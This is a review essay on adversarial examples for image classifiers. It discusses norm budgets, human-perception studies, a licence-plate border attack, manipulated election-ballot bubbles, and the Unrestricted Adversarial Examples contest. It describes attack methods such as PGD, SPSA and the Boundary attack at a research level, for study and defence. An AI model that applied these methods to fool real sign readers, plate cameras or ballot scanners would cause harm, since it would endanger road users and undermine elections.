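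The researchers tested a printed border that surrounds the plate without covering any of it. AI coding assistants wrote all the code, and the attack cost less than $100. Across all outdoor photographs, a border meant to prevent reading cut the number of correct readings by 49.2%. The reduction was 60.0% in full sunlight, and 72.5% when they added the border to photographs digitally. Another border, meant to make the reader output a particular false number, succeeded 13.8% of the time, although the false number differed from the real one by only two characters.

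Both borders did badly at night with a camera flash, because the licence plates reflected light strongly and stood out from their surroundings. The border meant to prevent reading increased correct readings by 35%. A digital test with a norm budget would probably not have revealed this failure.

The study was limited to one car, one plate and one open-source reader. The researchers also assumed that the attacker already had the reader's weights and code, so the restriction on access is looser than it first sounds. Their claim of legality rests on their own reading of Texas statutes and court decisions. They noted that the border looks very unnatural to a person, and suggested that defenders could detect it or process the image to weaken its effect. Still, a reader can dispute each of these assumptions by looking at the law or at how people use the cameras, which is hard to do for a choice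 between 8/255 and 16/255.

### The test-set attack

Gilmer and colleagues also argued that a defence designed for a norm budget can make a system easier to attack in other ways. Their example is the test-set attack, in which the attacker submits ordinary, unaltered images until the model gets one wrong. For a model with error rate r on such images, this takes 1/r attempts on average, or 50 if the error rate is 2%.

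Defences against small perturbations often raise the ordinary error rate, and Gilmer and colleagues listed eleven papers in which they did. If a defence raised that rate from 2% to 5%, an attacker who tries ordinary inputs until the model gets one wrong would need 20 attempts on average instead of 50. The defended model is weaker against this attacker, however well it performs inside the norm ball.

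Users of Not Hotdog, a phone app that judges whether a photograph shows a hot dog, have done something like this for fun and posted its mistakes on Twitter, including a granola bar and a dachshund in a hot-dog costume. Nobody can feed a passing car one photograph after another, but someone with a copy of its model could test it on photographs of real signs and learn which ones it misreads, without altering anything.

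Goodfellow disagreed with his co-authors about what follows from this. They recommended reducing ordinary test error, and suggested that a model should be easier to attack if it errs on a larger volume of possible inputs. In a separate passage, Goodfellow replied that an ordinary test set may not resemble the conditions in which people use a model, and that the volume of errors is usually irrelevant. Security depends more on whether errors are easy to find, can be repeated, and carry over to other models. The fast gradient sign method reaches only a tiny part of the space of possible images, yet it finds errors in most undefended models very reliably.

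Goodfellow (2019), in *A Research Agenda*, took the disagreement further. Once an attacker has found a mistake, they can submit the same image again and again. Over m attempts, the error rate becomes

(m − 1/r) / m

With 10,000 attempts and an ordinary error rate of 2%, the attacker's success rate is about 99.5%. Keeping it down to 5% would require an ordinary error rate of about 1 in 9,500, which Goodfellow thought was probably out of reach for many tasks. Lower test error is therefore not a sufficient defence, and neither is adversarial training, because the trained model still gives the same answer to the same image every time. Goodfellow suggested research on models that keep changing while in use.

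How well a low error rate deters attackers depends on whether they can practise safely. In one of Goodfellow's examples, an intruder who tries to fool a guarded face-recognition system risks arrest at each attempt, so a low error rate is a deterrent. An intruder who can buy the same system can test it at home without that risk. People who attack cars may also be able to practise safely, since anyone can buy a car and try out signs on private land. A sign that fools one car may fool every other car with the same software.

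### How common attacks would have to be

In 2018, Goodfellow proposed choosing between ordinary accuracy and accuracy under attack by estimating how often attackers would be present. The paper reproduces a comparison in which one defended model is better than an undefended one only if attackers are present at least 7.1% of the time. Even this calculation assumes attackers keep to an L-infinity budget.

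Raff and colleagues offered a simple formula for the same choice. Suppose that an ordinary model is right on a share A of normal inputs, that attackers supply a share p of all inputs, and that a robust version of the model is less accurate by z. Suppose also that attacks always fool the ordinary model, that they do no better than normal inputs against the robust one, and that every error costs the same. The robust model is then worth having, before training costs, if

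z < A × p

With 95% accuracy and attacks making up 1% of inputs, the robust model can afford to lose no more than 0.95 percentage points.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that a successful attack and an ordinary error do equal harm. If an attack does 100 times as much harm, the same reasoning allows a loss of about 48 points of ordinary accuracy. That ratio may be realistic for bank fraud, where an ordinary borrower might repay a mistaken loan and a criminal will not. It seems less realistic for road signs, because running a stop sign is dangerous whether or not someone caused the error on purpose, although an attacker could choose an especially dangerous intersection. Attackers would presumably also supply far less than 1% of the signs a car sees. On these assumptions, robustness would justify only a very small loss of ordinary accuracy in a sign classifier.

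### Background changes and drawn lines

Gilmer and colleagues then tested a well-known defence against a less restricted attacker. They chose the model that Madry and colleagues had trained on MNIST's handwritten digits with an L-infinity budget of 0.3. Despite many attempts, nobody had broken it within that budget. The new attacker could change an image in any way that left the digit clearly readable. This attacker represented someone who wants to post a prohibited picture of a person and keep that person recognisable.

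One attack changed the background freely but left the digit and its immediate surroundings alone. The background was every pixel more than two steps, counted horizontally and vertically, from any pixel brighter than 0.7. The model's robustness to this attack was 0%. As with the stickers, a norm ball large enough to include the altered images would also have contained images of other digits.

They also tried drawing a line across the image at a random angle. This attack needed no access to the model's weights, design or training data, and it took a median of six queries to cause an error.

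These results show that training at 0.3 gave no useful protection against such changes, but they do not show that it made the model worse than an ordinary one. Madry and colleagues had not promised protection outside the budget. Under the standards that Carlini and colleagues proposed in 2019, an attack that exceeds a defence's stated limits does not count as breaking it, though it may show that the defence has limited practical use. This rule is fair for judging a paper's claims, but someone who wants to use the model still has to know which changes an attacker will make.

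According to Gilmer and colleagues, the 2014 paper introduced the fixed budget as an easily scored toy problem, in the hope that solutions would carry over to other problems. By 2018, the best solutions simply optimised the score and did not seem to carry over. Gilmer and colleagues suggested testing models on kinds of alteration the developers had kept out of training, which would at least show whether a defence worked on something new.

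### Reasons other than security

Gilmer and colleagues did not want researchers to stop studying small perturbations. They suggested presenting this work as a contribution to machine learning in general, since an error that an attacker finds is still an error worth removing. Goodfellow added in a footnote that such work is useful basic research when it reveals how deep networks function or fail, and that it may later matter for security.

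Carlini and colleagues, including Goodfellow, gave two such reasons. One is to measure how far machines fall short of people, who cope with small perturbations much better. The other is to find rare failures. If a system fails once in a billion cases, a million random tests have about a 0.1% chance of revealing the failure, whereas a deliberate search for the worst case may find it quickly. This is a good reason to search for worst cases in driving software, but a small norm ball leaves out many things that happen on real roads, such as heavy rain or a branch in front of a sign.

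Later defenders of norm budgets have made broader claims. *RobustBench* (2020), a public ranking of robust models, also treats resistance to small perturbations as a minimum standard, but lists benefits outside security, such as models that are easier to interpret or to adapt to new tasks. *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (2023) calls robustness in ℓp norms, the family that includes L2 and L-infinity, the "bedrock" for other kinds of robustness. It also argues that nobody can formally define when two images have the same meaning, which makes it hard to replace the norm ball with "any change that preserves the content". It concedes that researchers have hardly explored whether a robust model makes the larger system around it safer.

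## Experiments on what people notice and when an image changes meaning

Researchers can rely on people's judgement instead of a formal definition of when two images mean the same thing. They can ask whether someone sees a difference between two images, or show an altered image alone and ask what it depicts. Judged this way, a pixel-norm budget can exclude changes that leave a picture's meaning intact and include changes that turn a picture of one thing into a picture of another.

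### Moving a sign and brightening it

Suppose that a 32 by 32 image shows a sign with six vertical edges in its design, each 20 rows high, and that the colour values jump by 0.8 at each edge. The camera turns very slightly, and the picture moves sideways by one pixel. One column of pixels changes at each edge, which makes 6 × 20 = 120 pixels, or 360 colour values:

‖δ‖₂ = 0.8 × √360 ≈ 15.2

The sign still means the same thing, but the L2 norm of the change is about 30 times a common budget of 0.5 and two and a half times that of the sticker in the earlier example. Its L-infinity norm is 0.8, or 204/255.

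If the sun comes out and every colour value rises by 0.1, the L-infinity norm of the change is 25.5/255, more than three times the usual budget of 8/255. The L2 norm is 0.1 × √3,072, or about 5.5, which is 11 times the budget of 0.5. This example is simplified, since real sunlight would raise bright values more than dark ones, and values above 0.9 cannot rise by the full 0.1.

Engineers commonly add shifted and brightened copies to a classifier's training images, so a classifier may cope well with both changes. The norm is still a poor measure of similarity. The two speed-limit signs in the earlier example, which differ in one digit, were about 7.7 apart in L2. By that measure, moving a sign one pixel sideways is about twice as large a change as replacing it with a different speed limit.

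### The point at which a change becomes visible

Researchers who used norm budgets rarely checked them against human vision. *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (Sen, Zhu and colleagues, 2019) surveyed 32 papers and found 27 widely cited ones that used pixel norms in attacks. About half of the 27 did so because other papers had, a fifth assumed without evidence that norms match perception, and the rest gave no reason.

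Sen and colleagues turned the assumption into a hypothesis that an experiment could refute. The common norms belong to a family, the p-norms:

‖δ‖ₚ = (Σ |δᵢ|ᵖ)^(1/p)

The p-norm is L2 when p is 2 and approaches L-infinity as p grows. The hypothesis was that, for some value of p, each picture has a threshold, and people notice a change to the picture exactly when the change's p-norm reaches that threshold.

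The researchers recruited 68 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk and kept the 42 who passed every attention check. Participants saw photographs of a panda, a macaw and a cat, each 299 by 299 pixels. The researchers tested ten kinds of change on each photograph, including scattered dots, a rectangle in the centre, and patterns from the fast gradient sign method and PGD. Participants used the right and left arrow keys to strengthen or weaken a change step by step, and submitted the picture when it first looked different from the original.

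The L2 norm at the threshold varied with the kind of change, which suggests that people weren't judging by L2. For the macaw, the median was about 1,049 for the PGD pattern, on the 0-to-255 scale, and 4,402 for an even fade of the whole picture towards mid-grey. Spread over the picture's 268,203 colour values, those norms correspond to roughly 2 steps per value for the PGD pattern and 8.5 for the fade. The L-infinity norm at the threshold also varied. On the cat, people noticed a rectangle of 101 by 101 pixels at a median of 12 steps and one of 8 by 12 pixels at a median of 35.

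One comparison ruled out every p at once by varying only where the changed pixels were. Two changes to the cat photograph each altered 288 red values by the same amount, a. A p-norm ignores location, so both changes have the same norm, a × 288^(1/p), and people should have noticed both at the same a, whichever p is correct. The median a at which people noticed the change was 62 steps when the 288 values were scattered across the picture and 37 when they were around the cat's eyes.

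People even noticed a smaller change to the panda image sooner than a larger one that contained it. The median threshold was 6 steps when only the big central rectangle changed and 9.5 when the whole picture did. Sen and colleagues suspected that the rectangle's edge stood out against the panda's black and white fur.

They also looked for the measure that came closest, meaning the one that varied least across all the pictures participants submitted. The 3-norm varied less than L2, L-infinity and the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares the brightness, contrast and pattern of two images and equals 1 if they are identical. But the 3-norm still varied a great deal from one kind of change to another, and the study used only three photographs, all of animals, so the choice of 3 may not hold for other pictures.

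### Looking alike and being close

A person can notice a change and still see the same object. *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples* (Sharif, Bauer and Reiter, 2018) tested how people categorise altered thumbnails of handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 photographs. People sometimes put two altered versions of an image into different categories, even though both were equally far from the original in L0, L2 or L-infinity. *Perceptually Constrained Adversarial Attacks* (Hameed and György, 2021) summarises the paper as concluding that a small norm is neither necessary nor sufficient for two images to look alike.

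Hameed and György made two altered versions of a handwritten 3 whose changes had L2 norms of 2.69 and 2.67, and nearly equal L1 norms (the sum of the sizes of all the changes) and L-infinity norms. Judging by eye rather than with a panel, they found one version almost unrecognisable and the other easy to read. The SSIM scores differed clearly, at 0.39 and 0.58.

Hameed and György then used SSIM instead of a norm to limit an attack on a digit classifier trained with an L-infinity budget of 0.3. PGD within that budget succeeded on 7% of images, and the SSIM attack succeeded on nearly all of them. However, they report that Sharif and colleagues had found that measures like SSIM fail on rotated or shifted images, so SSIM would not solve the problem of the sign that moves by one pixel.

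Critics of L2 sometimes overstate the evidence against it. In *Perceptual Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks for CNN-based Image Classification*, Fezza, Bakhti and colleagues (2019) applied six attacks at five strengths to 12 photographs, producing 360 altered images. Eighteen people in a laboratory saw each altered image beside its original and rated the damage from 1, "very annoying", to 5, "imperceptible". The researchers compared these ratings with three norms and 15 established measures of image quality.

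L-infinity had by far the lowest correlation with the ratings, at 0.517, where 1 would be perfect agreement. L2 reached 0.914, and the best measure, which was based on human vision, reached 0.977. When Fezza and colleagues compared only how each measure ranked the images, L2 scored 0.958, which tied it for second among all 18 measures, ahead of SSIM at 0.939.

Fezza and colleagues concluded that norms in general are unsuitable, but their results support this for L-infinity and hardly for L2. L2 probably did better because all six attacks add similar patterns to a photograph, at strengths from invisible to severe, and almost any sensible measure can rank more noise above less. L2 failed when Sen and colleagues compared very different kinds of changes. It may therefore be a fair guide to how visible a typical digital attack is, but a poor one once the attacker can also move, fade or recolour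 the picture.

### How visible a change of 8/255 is

*Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi, 2020) is the study most directly relevant to the usual budget. Workers on Mechanical Turk made about 14,000 judgements of 2,800 pairs of photographs. For each judgement, a worker saw one image for a second, a blank screen for a quarter of a second, and the other image for a second, then chose "same" or "different". When the images were identical, workers answered "different" 4.1% of the time, which gives a baseline for careless or mistaken answers.

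| Limit on the attack | Share of pairs that people called different |
|---|---|
| L-infinity, 2/255 | 7% |
| L-infinity, 4/255 | 11% |
| L-infinity, 8/255 | 39% |

People probably notice more when they have more time. Sen and colleagues' participants could switch back and forth between the pictures, and their median threshold for the fast gradient sign pattern on the panda image works out to about 4 steps per colour value, half the usual budget. The two experiments also differed in that Laidlaw and colleagues generated their images against adversarially trained classifiers, which may make the patterns look different.

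Defenders of norm budgets can reply that perturbations within a small enough ball are reliably invisible, and the figures for 2/255 support them. They can add that a visible pattern need not change what a picture shows. Probably few of the people who noticed a difference at 8/255 would have named a different object. A budget of 8/255 therefore looks reasonable for keeping the labels of photographs correct, though it is too large to guarantee that nobody will notice the change.

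But a norm ball small enough to contain only invisible changes leaves out many others that people barely notice. Laidlaw and colleagues also tested slight warping of the image, at a strength where people called 17% of pairs different. A classifier trained against L-infinity attacks labelled 55.7% of images correctly under the 4/255 attack, but only 4.6% under the warping attack.

### A distance learned by a neural network

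Laidlaw and colleagues proposed replacing the pixel norm with LPIPS (Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity), which other researchers had introduced in 2018. To compute it, one runs both images through an image classifier and records its activations, the internal values that the network calculates at several layers on the way to an answer. At each position in a layer, one rescales the activations so that together they have length 1, and then divides by the square root of the layer's area so that large layers do not dominate. Joining all the results for an image x gives a long list, φ(x). The distance is

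d(x₁, x₂) = ‖φ(x₁) − φ(x₂)‖₂

This is still an L2 norm, but it measures a difference in the network's activations and not in the pixels.

LPIPS tracked perception well, and better than L2 and SSIM did. When LPIPS was computed with AlexNet, an early image classifier, the average distance for each attack had a correlation of 0.94 with the share of pairs that people called different. Because this correlation uses averages, it does not establish how well LPIPS predicts whether someone will notice a change to a particular image.

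Training with a better measure of similarity also produced a better defence. One classifier, trained against attacks within an LPIPS ball, was tested on a 100-class subset of ImageNet with five other kinds of attack: L-infinity, L2, warping, recolouring, and changes to the compressed image file. It withstood all five on 32.5% of images, compared with 12.3% for a classifier trained against L2 attacks and 0.5% for one trained against L-infinity attacks. However, its accuracy on unaltered images was 72.6%, compared with 89.1% for ordinary training.

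*Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues, 2026) describes attacks on models that answer questions about pictures, with an L-infinity budget of 8/255. For scale, it compares the altered images with the results of two ordinary, harmless operations: saving the picture as a high-quality JPEG, and trimming it by two pixels before resizing it.

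| Change | LPIPS (0 = identical) | SSIM (1 = identical) |
|---|---|---|
| High-quality JPEG | 0.006 | 0.967 |
| Attack at 8/255 | 0.067 | 0.892 |
| Two-pixel crop and resize | 0.074 | 0.696 |

A crop that most people would never think about changes an image slightly more than the attack does when measured by LPIPS, and much more when measured by SSIM. This supports the view that 8/255 is a small change, but the crop would probably exceed that budget many times over, because it moves edges as the one-pixel shift does. Khanmohammadi and colleagues noted that some of their changes were perceptible on close inspection.

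Because a neural network computes the learned distance, an attacker can exploit the network's mistakes. Laidlaw and colleagues built two attacks that search within an LPIPS ball, and the same limit of 0.5 did not produce equally visible changes. People called 9% of image pairs different for one attack and 27% for the other, though part of this gap may come from how close each attack came to the limit. The more visible attack also fooled classifiers more effectively, cutting the LPIPS-trained classifier's accuracy to 2.4%.

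Sen and colleagues found a related problem with a simpler distance, based only on the last hidden layer of a classifier. When people first noticed a change to the macaw, the median distance was 1.8 for scattered red dots and 13.6 for the PGD pattern. An attack designed to disturb a network's activations can change them a lot before a person sees much. PGD had targeted the same network used to measure the distance, so a distance based on a different network might match what people notice more closely.

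Researchers may never find a perfect distance, because finding one is at least as hard as solving the classification problem. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, considered a distance that always places images with the same label closer together than images with different labels. Anyone who had such a distance could classify a new image perfectly by copying the label of its nearest labelled example. A distance taken from an imperfect classifier is likely to be imperfect too.

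A threat model limited to changes people cannot see would exclude the attack on the stop sign, even if it predicted perfectly what people notice. Laidlaw and colleagues deliberately set this limit, and they excluded patches because people can see them.

### Changing the label inside the ball

Tramèr and colleagues looked for changes that a model should respond to but does not, whereas all the experiments above concern changes it should ignore. They altered a handwritten digit, within a norm budget, until people read it as a different digit, then checked whether robust models still gave the old answer. In one example, changing 20 pixels turns a 3 into a 5.

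Their automated attack, which does not use the model, takes a test image, such as an 8, and compares it with training images of other digits, rotating and shifting each one slightly to line it up with the 8. It then picks the closest one and changes the 8 towards it as far as the budget permits. The L0 version also groups the pixels that differ between the two images into clusters and tries changing only some of the clusters. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand in an image editor that enforced the budget.

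Forty people then labelled 100 digits each, half of which were unaltered. An attack counted as successful if at least 70% of the people who saw the image agreed on a new label. People were almost unanimous on the unaltered digits.

| Change | Share of digits that people relabelled |
|---|---|
| L0, automated (about 26 pixels on average, when successful) | 55% |
| L-infinity 0.3, automated | 21% |
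| L-infinity 0.3, by hand | 26% |
| L-infinity 0.4, automated | 37% |
| L-infinity 0.4, by hand | 88% |

The most serious result came from a model with a mathematical proof that at least 87% of its answers on the test set were correct and would stay the same under any L-infinity change of up to 0.4. On the 100 automated examples at 0.4, the model gave the original label 96% of the time, which is consistent with the proof. But its labels matched the ones people gave the altered digits only 63% of the time, and only 12% of the time on the 50 examples made by hand. The proof was mathematically correct, but it guaranteed a constant answer in a region where the correct answer changes.

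Models without such a proof had the same weakness. On the L-infinity examples at 0.3 that changed people's minds, an undefended classifier gave the new label 33% of the time, and a model adversarially trained at 0.3 never did. These percentages come from a small number of digit images. But Tramèr and colleagues also trained models with a range of budgets, and agreement with people fell as the budget rose. Even models with budgets below 0.1 matched people's labels less often than the undefended one.

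A model can ignore changes that matter and still score well on a test set. Tramèr and colleagues attribute this to clues in image datasets that predict the label without defining it. In MNIST, an image with many bright pixels is fairly likely to be an 8, and a change of 0.4 per pixel barely affects that clue. A model can be very robust by relying on it, although a person identifies an 8 by its shape.

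These results also qualify the best argument for small budgets. People relabelled about a quarter of the digits after changes of only 0.3, even though Yang and colleagues' measurements suggest that any budget up to about 0.37 is safe. They found that the closest two MNIST images from different classes were 0.737 apart, but they measured only images in the dataset, and people can recognise many digits that are not in it.

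Tramèr and colleagues argue that no budget avoids two kinds of error at once. Let ε* be the size of the smallest change that makes people label an image differently. If the norm does not match human judgement, some harmless changes are larger than ε*. A model robust only up to ε* may still fail on those changes, while a model robust beyond ε* will give the old answer to some images whose correct label has changed. In the road-sign example, the harmless one-pixel shift has an L2 norm of 15.2 and the sign with a different speed limit is only 7.7 away, so any L2 budget large enough to allow the shift also allows the change of speed limit.

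The argument applies to a norm ball used alone. A defender could choose a small ball and handle shifts separately. The researchers tried something close to this by rotating and shifting digits during adversarial training. These models agreed with people more often, but those with large budgets still did worse than an undefended model.

It is less clear how far the problem extends to photographs. Tramèr and colleagues chose MNIST because it was the only task on which anyone had trained models to withstand perturbations within large norm balls. They showed that an L2 change of 19 can replace a goldfinch with a pineapple, while random noise of the same norm is invisible. They also cited work in which an L-infinity change of 16/255 made a cat look like a shower-curtain print, and Sharif and colleagues' finding that 25/255 could reliably mislead people about CIFAR-10 thumbnails. These results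 suggest that budgets can't grow much larger, and that some of the budgets in driving research, which go up to 32/255, should be checked with people, but they aren't evidence that labels change at 8/255.

### Printed ballots and a panel of experts

*Analyzing Physical Adversarial Example Threats to Machine Learning in Election Systems* (Kamal, Eada and colleagues, 2026) had people choose the perturbation budgets. The attacker in this study has taken control of a printer that produces American paper ballots, and adds faint marks to an empty bubble so that a classifier reads it as a vote. Voters must not suspect that anyone has filled in the bubble or tampered with the ballot. This is a more convincing reason for subtlety than most papers on norm budgets offer, because voters hold the altered ballot and would presumably complain if they noticed the marks.

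Each bubble is a 40-by-50-pixel greyscale image. Six election-security experts looked at printed examples and voted on which level of each attack would pass as imperceptible.

| What the budget limits | Levels tested | Level chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Largest change to any pixel (L-infinity) | 4/255 to 255/255 | 16/255 |
| Sum of all changes (L1) | 2 to 2,000 | 20 |
| L2 | 1 to 45 | 2 |
| Number of pixels, with any change (L0) | 1 to 2,000 | 1 |
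| Change to each of at most 20 pixels | 4/255 to 255/255 | 64/255 |

The experts also chose one pixel for a second version of the L0 attack. Their choices do not fit any single norm. They accepted a change of 16/255 when it could cover the whole image and 64/255 when it could affect only 20 pixels. Changing all 2,000 pixels by the full 16/255 gives an L2 norm of about 2.8 and an L1 norm of about 125, which exceeds the budgets they set for those norms. Some of the inconsistency comes from the coarse levels, since the L0 options jumped from 1 pixel to 10, but a single L-infinity limit still could not have reproduced the panel's decisions.

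Kamal and colleagues then printed and scanned 144,000 altered bubbles across all the attacks, levels and models. On the stored images, the L-infinity attack at 16/255 reduced two of the four classifiers to 0% accuracy. After printing, scanning and a step that removed printing noise, both classified all of those images correctly. The L1 attack survived printing and scanning better, with one classifier's accuracy at 49.9% on the stored images and 50.1% on the printed ones. Half the test images were empty bubbles and half were filled, and a score near 50% often meant that the classifier read every empty bubble as a vote.

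The most effective attack on a computer was not always the most effective when printed, even with the same budget and observers. Scanning a flat sheet also distorts an image far less than road conditions do.

### What a passing driver sees

In the visibility experiments, participants could compare the altered photograph with the original. Fezza and colleagues showed the two side by side, Laidlaw and colleagues showed the original about a second before or after the altered version, and Sen and colleagues let participants bring back the original by pressing a key. Sen and colleagues acknowledged that a real inspector may have no original for comparison.

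A driver approaching a stop sign has no unaltered copy to compare it with, only a memory of what stop signs generally look like. At 30 miles per hour, the driver covers the last 250 feet in less than six seconds and spends part of that time looking at other things.

Drivers are therefore likely to miss small changes that people in a laboratory would notice. Someone switching between two pictures can find a faint pattern of 4/255, but a person in a moving car would almost certainly miss it. Drivers are also used to signs with rust, bent corners and graffiti, which is why the stickers of 2017 could be so visible.

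A more relevant experiment would briefly show people an altered sign, without the original, and ask what a driver should do and whether anything about the sign seemed worth reporting. A road-maintenance worker would judge the sign more strictly than a driver, because the worker has time to stop and knows the official design. But even the worker would compare the sign with that design rather than with a photograph of the same sign from the day before.

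## The Unrestricted Adversarial Examples contest

In September 2018, two months after Gilmer and colleagues criticised the usual rules, researchers at Google Brain and OpenAI proposed a contest without a norm budget in *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018). Attackers would be able to submit any image, and human judges would decide what it showed. The judges would see the image with no original beside it, much as a driver sees a sign. An unrestricted adversarial example is an input that people label clearly and a model labels wrongly, however far it lies from any known image.

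Brown and colleagues estimated what fraction of all possible 229 by 229 greyscale images fall within an L-infinity budget of 16/255 around at least one of 40,152 ImageNet test images. By their formula, the fraction is about one in 10^47,354 (the paper prints an exponent of 4,494, apparently a slip). This is weaker evidence against norm budgets than it looks, because nearly all possible images are meaningless noise and an attacker needs one that people recognise.

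### Bird or bicycle

The model's task was to tell birds from bicycles. Brown and colleagues wanted a task that people find easy, that ordinary classifiers can do perfectly on unaltered test images, and that nobody could solve with hand-written rules. An attacker could photograph a bird, render one in 3D software, combine several pictures or use an image generator (Brown and Olsson, 2018, *Introducing the Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge*).

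At least three people would judge each image. All of them had to be certain that it contained one of the two objects and not the other, which ruled out a bird riding a bicycle. The object also had to be real or a photorealistic rendering, fill at least half of the image, and be completely visible.

These conditions put the labels beyond reasonable dispute, but they also made the contest narrower than its name suggests. A similar rule for road signs might exclude the 2017 stop sign, since stickers covered part of it. It would certainly exclude a sign half hidden by a branch, even though a car still has to recognize it.

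### Rules for defenders and attackers

A defence could output "bird", "bicycle" or "abstain". It would be broken if it gave a confident wrong label to even one image on which the judges were unanimous. It could abstain on any number of attacked images, and its developers could use any method to decide when it should abstain, such as checking for signs of tampering.

A model that always abstained would never be wrong, so each defence also had to answer at least 80% of a private set of clean images without a mistake. Developers who submitted many versions might still learn enough about this set to build a model that answered only those images. The organisers reserved the right to run further tests to catch this.

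Attackers would get the model's weights and all the code for training and running it. Brown and colleagues insisted on this because they wanted models that make no confident mistakes, rather than ones whose mistakes are hard to find.

Every few weeks, a review board would choose the most promising defences and offer a small prize for breaking each one. The first of these defences to survive 90 days would win half of the prize fund, and the other half would go to attackers. The organisers had not yet decided the size of the fund. They would publish the submitted attack images each week, and any new defence would have to withstand all the earlier images. Defenders could appeal if they thought an image was ambiguous.

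In many papers, the researchers who propose a defence also test it. The contest would have given outsiders a financial incentive to break the defences.

### The warm-up

Before opening the contest, the organisers wanted a model to withstand three fixed attacks. Two changed pixel values. SPSA searched an L-infinity ball, making small changes to an image and estimating the gradient from the resulting changes in the model's probabilities. The Boundary attack needed only the model's predicted labels. It followed the boundary between "bird" and "bicycle" to look for a misclassified image close to the original in L2.

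The third attack rotated and shifted the picture. An attacker who tries 31 angles with five horizontal and five vertical shifts, for example, has only 775 combinations and can test them all. Such changes can be very large in a pixel norm, as in the earlier example of a sign that moved by one pixel. They also happen on roads without any attacker, when a signpost leans or a camera sits slightly crooked. Citing earlier research, Brown and colleagues wrote that a defence against small changes to every pixel does not protect against small rotations.

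The scoreboard gave each model's accuracy at 80% coverage, meaning the model could abstain on a fifth of the images. ResNet is a widely used design for image classifiers.

| Model | Clean images | Shifts and rotations | SPSA (L-infinity) | Boundary attack (L2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet trained on ImageNet | 100% | 92.2% | 1.6% | 4.0% |
| ResNet trained on the contest's extra images | 98.8% | 49.5% | 2.5% | 8.0% |
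| Entry of January 2019 | 100% | 99.5% | 100% | 95.0% |
| Entry of December 2019 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The first ResNet had no special defence. It coped well with shifts and rotations, perhaps because ImageNet is so large and varied, but the pixel attacks defeated it almost every time. Adversarial training did not reliably produce resistance to pixel attacks. On a simpler companion task, a small network trained against PGD kept 19.6% accuracy under SPSA and 0% under each of the other two attacks.

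*Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (2019) describes the method behind the January entry, a form of adversarial training that its developers adapted to include spatial changes. When they ran the Boundary attack on a model trained this way, the altered bicycles had obvious features of birds, and vice versa. The model still gave the original labels. Human judges might have rejected some of these pictures as ambiguous.

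Chongli Qin and Jonathan Uesato submitted the December entry. The warm-up's SPSA attack came from a paper on which Uesato was the lead author. According to the description accompanying their code, *Unrestricted Adversarial Challenge*, they started with a model trained on ImageNet with a penalty that keeps its loss close to linear around each image, then trained it on attacked images of birds and bicycles.

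Their perfect score is no evidence about unrestricted attacks, because the entrants knew all three methods in advance and nobody was trying to devise a fourth. Brown and colleagues had even published a trivial defence that completely stopped both pixel attacks by adding random noise to each image and reporting every answer with total certainty. The noise kept moving the boundary that the Boundary attack followed, and the all-or-nothing answers gave SPSA no gradient to estimate. This defence cannot stop an attack that tries every rotation and shift.

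The number of test images also matters. The warm-up used 1,000 images for SPSA, 1,000 for the spatial attack and 100 for the Boundary attack. A model that misclassifies one image in 10,000 has about a 90% chance of classifying 1,000 images without a mistake. In the open contest, an attacker with a copy of the model could have kept searching until they found an image it misclassified.

### What became of the contest

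The open contest appears never to have run, so nobody knows whether any defence would have lasted 90 days under its rules. After the December entry, the organisers said they were verifying it and preparing to launch, but there seems to be no record of a launch, a 90-day trial or a prize. Good First Issue's *unrestricted-adversarial-examples*, a directory page for the project's code, dates the last change to 17 September 2020.

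### Colour, texture and competition scores

Many researchers kept the term "unrestricted" but went back to looking for changes that people would not notice. Bhattad, Chong and colleagues (2019), in *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples via Semantic Manipulation*, altered colour and texture without limiting the pixel norm. For the colour attack, they used a model that colours black-and-white photographs based on a few colour hints, and adjusted the hints until the result fooled a classifier. They changed the colours of things that come in many colours, such as umbrellas, and kept those of things that look natural in only one, such as roads. The texture attack borrowed surface detail from a picture of the class that they wanted the classifier to report.

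Both attacks produced the chosen wrong label at least about 98% of the time when the attacker had the model's weights. In one example, the colour attack changed the words "stop sign" in an automatic caption to "cat sitting". Colour-attack images made for one network also fooled a different, adversarially trained network 10% to 19% of the time, compared with about 1.4% for images from two pixel attacks.

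In a study, 598 online workers saw altered images beside their originals for three seconds per pair and chose the more realistic image in each. If workers could not tell the two apart, they would choose the altered image about half the time. They chose it 47.6% of the time for the most cautious version of the colour attack and 43.3% for the main version of the texture attack.

A later and stricter study, *SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues, 2025), got a very different result for the same colour attack. It collected ratings from 346 people on six unrestricted attacks. Each person rated 50 real and 50 altered photographs, one at a time, from −2 ("definitely modified") to +2 ("definitely real"). An attack counted as imperceptible if the average ratings of real and altered images differed by no more than 0.2.

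All six attacks failed. Images from Bhattad and colleagues' colour attack averaged −1.67, while the real images averaged 0.92. The least noticeable attack still left a gap of 1.1 points and fooled the model only 8% of the time. The most effective attack fooled the model 92% of the time, but its altered images had the lowest rating. The results may differ from the earlier study's partly because Fazlija and colleagues attacked an adversarially trained model, which could have required larger changes to the images. They had also shown participants examples of altered images beforehand.

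Brown and colleagues did not require unrestricted adversarial examples to be imperceptible, as Fazlija and colleagues later did. In the 2018 contest, a bright purple sparrow would have been a valid attack as long as every judge could see that it was a bird. An attack could therefore have won the contest without meeting the later definition. The looser definition fits roadside attacks better, because the stickers used in 2017 were meant to be visible.

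A 2021 competition also rewarded similarity to the original. *Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet Competition* (Chen, Mao et al., 2021) reports that about a hundred teams made 3,007 submissions. In the final round, five people compared each successful attack with the original photograph, voted on whether its meaning had changed, and scored its quality.

Although the rules set no norm budget, the winning team used an ordinary L-infinity perturbation. For each image, it tried budgets from 4/255 to 64/255 and stopped at the smallest that fooled a separate group of models. Its average quality score was 2.85 out of 5, compared with 2.3 for the runner-up.

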